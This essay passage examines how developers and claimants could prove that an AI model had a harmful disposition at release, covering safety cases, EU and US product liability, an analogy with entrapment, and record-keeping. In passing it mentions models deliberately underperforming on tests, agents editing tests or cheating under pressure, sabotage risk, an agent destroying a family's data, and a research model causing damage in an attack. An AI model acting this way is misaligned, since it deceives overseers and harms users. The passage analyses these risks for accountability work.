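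If the threshold for acting is as low as a 5% suspicion, a developer that tests for dozens of faults will nearly always have to act on at least one. It therefore needs a modest response, such as another week of testing or a release to fewer users, so that it doesn't have to choose between ignoring the suspicion and cancelling the model.

### Who should have to prove it

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Before a release, that burden could fall on the developer, to show that its model is safe, or on a regulator, to show that the model is dangerous.

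Some industries put the burden of proof on the maker by requiring a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system would be safe enough if deployed in a particular way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from a safety engineering perspective in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also tie the argument to a given context. A safety case for the coding agent without memory would therefore not cover the agent once it has memory.

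OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines include hiding the chain of thought from automated graders and limiting how often a model may recognise tests before work stops. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, they cover only RL training and leave out deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers.

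The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. Before release, hardly anyone else can run the model, and afterwards the developer can usually answer questions in a day that would take an outsider months. If the accuser has to prove everything, a developer also benefits from not looking for the disposition and from losing its records.

Nobody can prove that a model lacks a disposition, however many tests it passes. In a hypothetical safety case that Anthropic sketched in 2024, the developer cannot rule out that its model can deliberately underperform on capability tests. A rule that required strict proof of safety would ban every model, so in practice a regulator has to ask for evidence that the risk is acceptably small.

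Even that takes a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine representative routes to catastrophe in 60 pages. A small developer could not do this for every release. A careful company also falls behind if its rivals skip the work. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause when it called for common standards.

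Developers who write their own safety cases may also talk themselves into believing them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who drew up its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the hazard. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake after several uneventful releases.

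These objections count against demanding proof that a disposition is absent and against letting developers judge their own evidence. They are much weaker against requiring a developer to state before release what it believes about its model's dispositions, give its evidence, and let someone else check. It would be reasonable to require the developer to justify the release and, if harm follows, to require the injured person to present a plausible case and the developer to disclose its records. The European Union's new liability law comes close to this approach for cases where harm has occurred.

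### The European directive

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (changed from 9 December by a correction in May 2026). An agent released in March 2026 would stay under the 1985 directive, although Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. This section therefore assumes that the invented release took place in March 2027.

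The family's loss qualifies, because Article 6 covers the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes. A company whose commercial code the agent ruined could not claim under this directive.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Proving the disposition is therefore only part of proving the defect, since a court also has to decide whether people are entitled to expect an agent not to behave that way. The court considers all the circumstances, including when the product reached the market or, if the manufacturer kept control of it after that, when it left the manufacturer's control.

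Article 4 defines control broadly. A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, or if it authorises or consents to someone else's modification. Developers who run a model on their own servers can replace the weights whenever they like, so their control may last as long as the product.

The developer's argument fits the defence in Article 11(1)(c), under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. But Article 11(2) removes this defence where the defect is due to software, including updates, or to a substantial modification, within the manufacturer's control. The reseller used the developer's own fine-tuning service, so the developer very likely authorised the change. If so, the family need not prove that the March weights had the tendency, because a bad update would make the developer liable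 just as a bad release would.

The date would matter if the reseller had downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them itself. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then sells it also counts as a manufacturer. The original developer would want to show that the March weights were sound, while the reseller would want to show that they were already defective, because Article 11(1)(g) protects a modifier who proves that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This rule will be awkward to apply to a neural network, since fine-tuning can change every weight slightly. Courts will also have to decide whether a developer keeps control of weights on other people's computers merely because it could publish a newer version.

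The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

- Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets.
- If the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
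- If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever of these is too hard to prove.

The defendant can rebut either presumption. One of the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) mentions machine learning as a technology that can make proof excessively difficult.

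The repository record and the review would probably make the family's claim plausible, whether they support a probability of 94% or 83%. The developer would then have to produce its February tests and explain them. For most outsiders, getting the developer to do this matters more than reaching a high probability on their own.

The developer has another defence under Article 11(1)(e), for defects that nobody could have discovered given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. What its own staff knew doesn't matter. If a published method would have found the tendency, the developer can't excuse itself by saying it never tried that method. The test covers the whole period of the manufacturer's control, so a method invented a year after release may count against a developer that still runs the model.

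### How far the member states have got

A directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026, and many countries were late. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Twelve other states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. The list seems to have missed Germany, which published its Act on 27 October. According to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), Sweden's parliamentary committee backed a bill that would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though its government said it would meet the deadline.

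Under general EU law, a claimant can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a family in a country without the new law would have to rely on the old national rules, which courts interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The new national laws also differ. Finland and Sweden, for example, have dropped the word "excessive" from the test of difficulty, which makes the presumption easier to obtain.

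Germany's disclosure rules changed on the way through parliament. Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) summarises an April hearing at which a representative of the chambers of commerce said that the draft lacked safeguards for trade secrets and could harm German business. The consumer federation wanted a right to information before any lawsuit, and criticised the lack of disclosure by third parties. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, doubted that Germany had the power to require disclosure by third parties.

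Parliament required it anyway. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can now order third parties such as suppliers and software providers to disclose evidence. If the family sued only the reseller, the court could still order the developer to disclose evidence. But a third party may refuse to reveal its own trade secrets, and refusing does not create a presumption that the product was defective. The Act also lets an independent expert examine sensitive material, such as source code or training data, without initially showing it to the other side.

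Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* explains that the government's draft already extended disclosure to testing materials, design records and monitoring data, and to documents that a defendant has to compile from information it already holds. It is less clear whether a court could order a developer to run new tests on old weights, because a new test produces information that nobody held before. In a dispute about a disposition, an order for new tests would often be the most useful one a court could make.

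Britain is outside the directive. Its Law Commission proposed in October to bring software and AI under strict product liability, but it does not expect to report until late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### The American approach

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a statement of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 2 defines a product as defective if its manufacture, design or warnings were at fault when it was sold or distributed. The date of sale or distribution is therefore still central to an American claim.

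A tendency that training put into every copy of a model looks like a design defect. Under the Restatement, the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Another version of the model might count as that alternative, such as the version of Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained with alignment environments but did not release. Anthropic could answer that the measured difference between that version and the released one was no larger than the usual variation between training runs.

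Section 3 lets a jury infer from circumstantial evidence that a product was defective when sold, without identifying the defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. In Speller v. Sears, Roebuck (2003), a woman died in a house fire. Her family blamed the refrigerator's wiring, and the defendants blamed grease on the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to trial because the family's experts had given reasons to rule out the stove, even though the fire had destroyed most of the evidence.

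The family with the lost photographs could try to exclude the reseller's fine-tuning, odd instructions and stray scripts in the same way. They would have more difficulty showing that such incidents ordinarily result from a defect. Refrigerators seldom catch fire unless something is wrong with them, but language models make mistakes every day, and a jury might not treat each one as a sign of a defect.

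It is also unclear when the "sale" of a subscription takes place if the developer changes the model's weights during it. Courts have not settled whether AI software is a product, although a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025).

A fix made after an accident is of little use in court as proof that the product was defective. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants from using later safety improvements to prove a defect, so that companies aren't discouraged from repairing their products. Under the milder European directive, a better later product is not enough by itself to make the earlier one defective. In either system, a test of the old weights helps a claimant more than the fact that the developer retrained them.

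### A comparison with entrapment

Criminal law has long dealt with tests that may create what they are meant to detect. In the early 1980s Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines with photographs of naked boys, which was legal at the time. After Congress outlawed such purchases, two government agencies wrote to him for 26 months under the names of invented organisations and a pen pal, and some of the letters urged him to resist censorship. He eventually ordered an illegal magazine from the government's own catalogue, and agents arrested him.

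In Jacobson v. United States (1992), the Supreme Court overturned Jacobson's conviction by five votes to four. It held that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a defendant was disposed to commit the crime before government agents first approached him. Jacobson's earlier, legal order did not prove this, because a willingness to do something legal is weak evidence of a willingness to break the law. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in dissent that the government had offered Jacobson only two chances to buy illegal material, and that he had taken both.

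The analogy is limited, because developers don't test models to punish them, and the entrapment defence exists partly to restrain the police, a concern with no counterpart here. Still, both sides of the court's argument can help in judging tests such as PropensityBench, which sends an agent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. The majority's view suggests measuring what the agent does before the first message, and not assuming that an agent that edits tests with permission would also edit them without it. O'Connor's view suggests recording how soon the agent gives in, since one that takes the first opportunity needed little persuading.

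An important difference is that a prompt does not change a model's weights, whereas twenty-six months of letters may have changed Jacobson. Nobody could restore the man he had been, but a tester can run the agent again from the start without the pressure. If pressure makes the agent cheat, the released weights did have a disposition to cheat under that pressure. Fine-tuning a model to bring out bad behaviour raises the Jacobson problem more directly, because it may train the tendency into the model.

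A developer also can't cite provocation to excuse its model, as a court might to excuse a person. If customers are likely to put an agent under the same pressure, the harm will be real whoever provoked it.

### The records that make proof possible

Nearly every dispute described here would be easier to settle if the developer had kept four kinds of records. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires some of them. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

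| Record | What it can establish | What the code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Archived weights, with the original prompts, tools and settings | What the released model does when someone runs it again | No duty to keep old weights |
| Hashes from release day | That the archived file is the released one | Evidence of authenticity where available, such as a hash if the developer distributes the files |
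| Dated test results | What the developer had measured by then | Descriptions of safety evaluations and their results, kept for at least ten years after release |
| Transcripts of tests, training and incidents | What the model did, and a point from which to replay it | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, in a report to the EU's AI Office |

The code also requires signatories to justify, before a model reaches the market, why they consider its risks acceptable. That document would be good evidence of what a developer believed at the time. But descriptions of old tests can't show whether the model had a disposition that nobody thought to test for before release. Testing the archived weights could show this, but the code does not require developers to keep them.

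Keeping a model's weights costs little, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Security is the larger burden, because a dangerous model remains dangerous in storage. OpenAI sensibly encrypted the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, but the outside investigators then could not query it. An archive needs a procedure for letting approved people run the weights in isolation.

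Transcripts are bulky and often private, so developers can't keep them all indefinitely. They could keep every transcript from safety tests, a sample from training, and everything connected with an incident. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage, which prevents anyone, including an agent with access to the company's systems, from editing a transcript later.

Records also need to last as long as people can sue. Claims under the European directive expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. The code requires developers to keep information about serious incidents for only five years.

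Companies may keep even sparser records of models they never sell, though an internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with European and Californian rules, covers models in external use, and internal models only in some cases that involve evading oversight.

The law only partly penalises a developer for discarding its records. The European duty of disclosure covers evidence that the defendant has, so a developer that deleted the March weights years before the lawsuit may not trigger the presumption for withholding them. In American federal courts, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the company should have been preserving them for a lawsuit and destroyed them to keep them from the other side. A developer is therefore usually not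 penalised for routine deletion before anyone complains.

An archive can also fail without anyone noticing, because old weights may not run on new hardware or software. Once a year, a developer could load each archived model, check its hash, and rerun a few prompts from its dated transcripts to confirm that it still behaves as it did at release.
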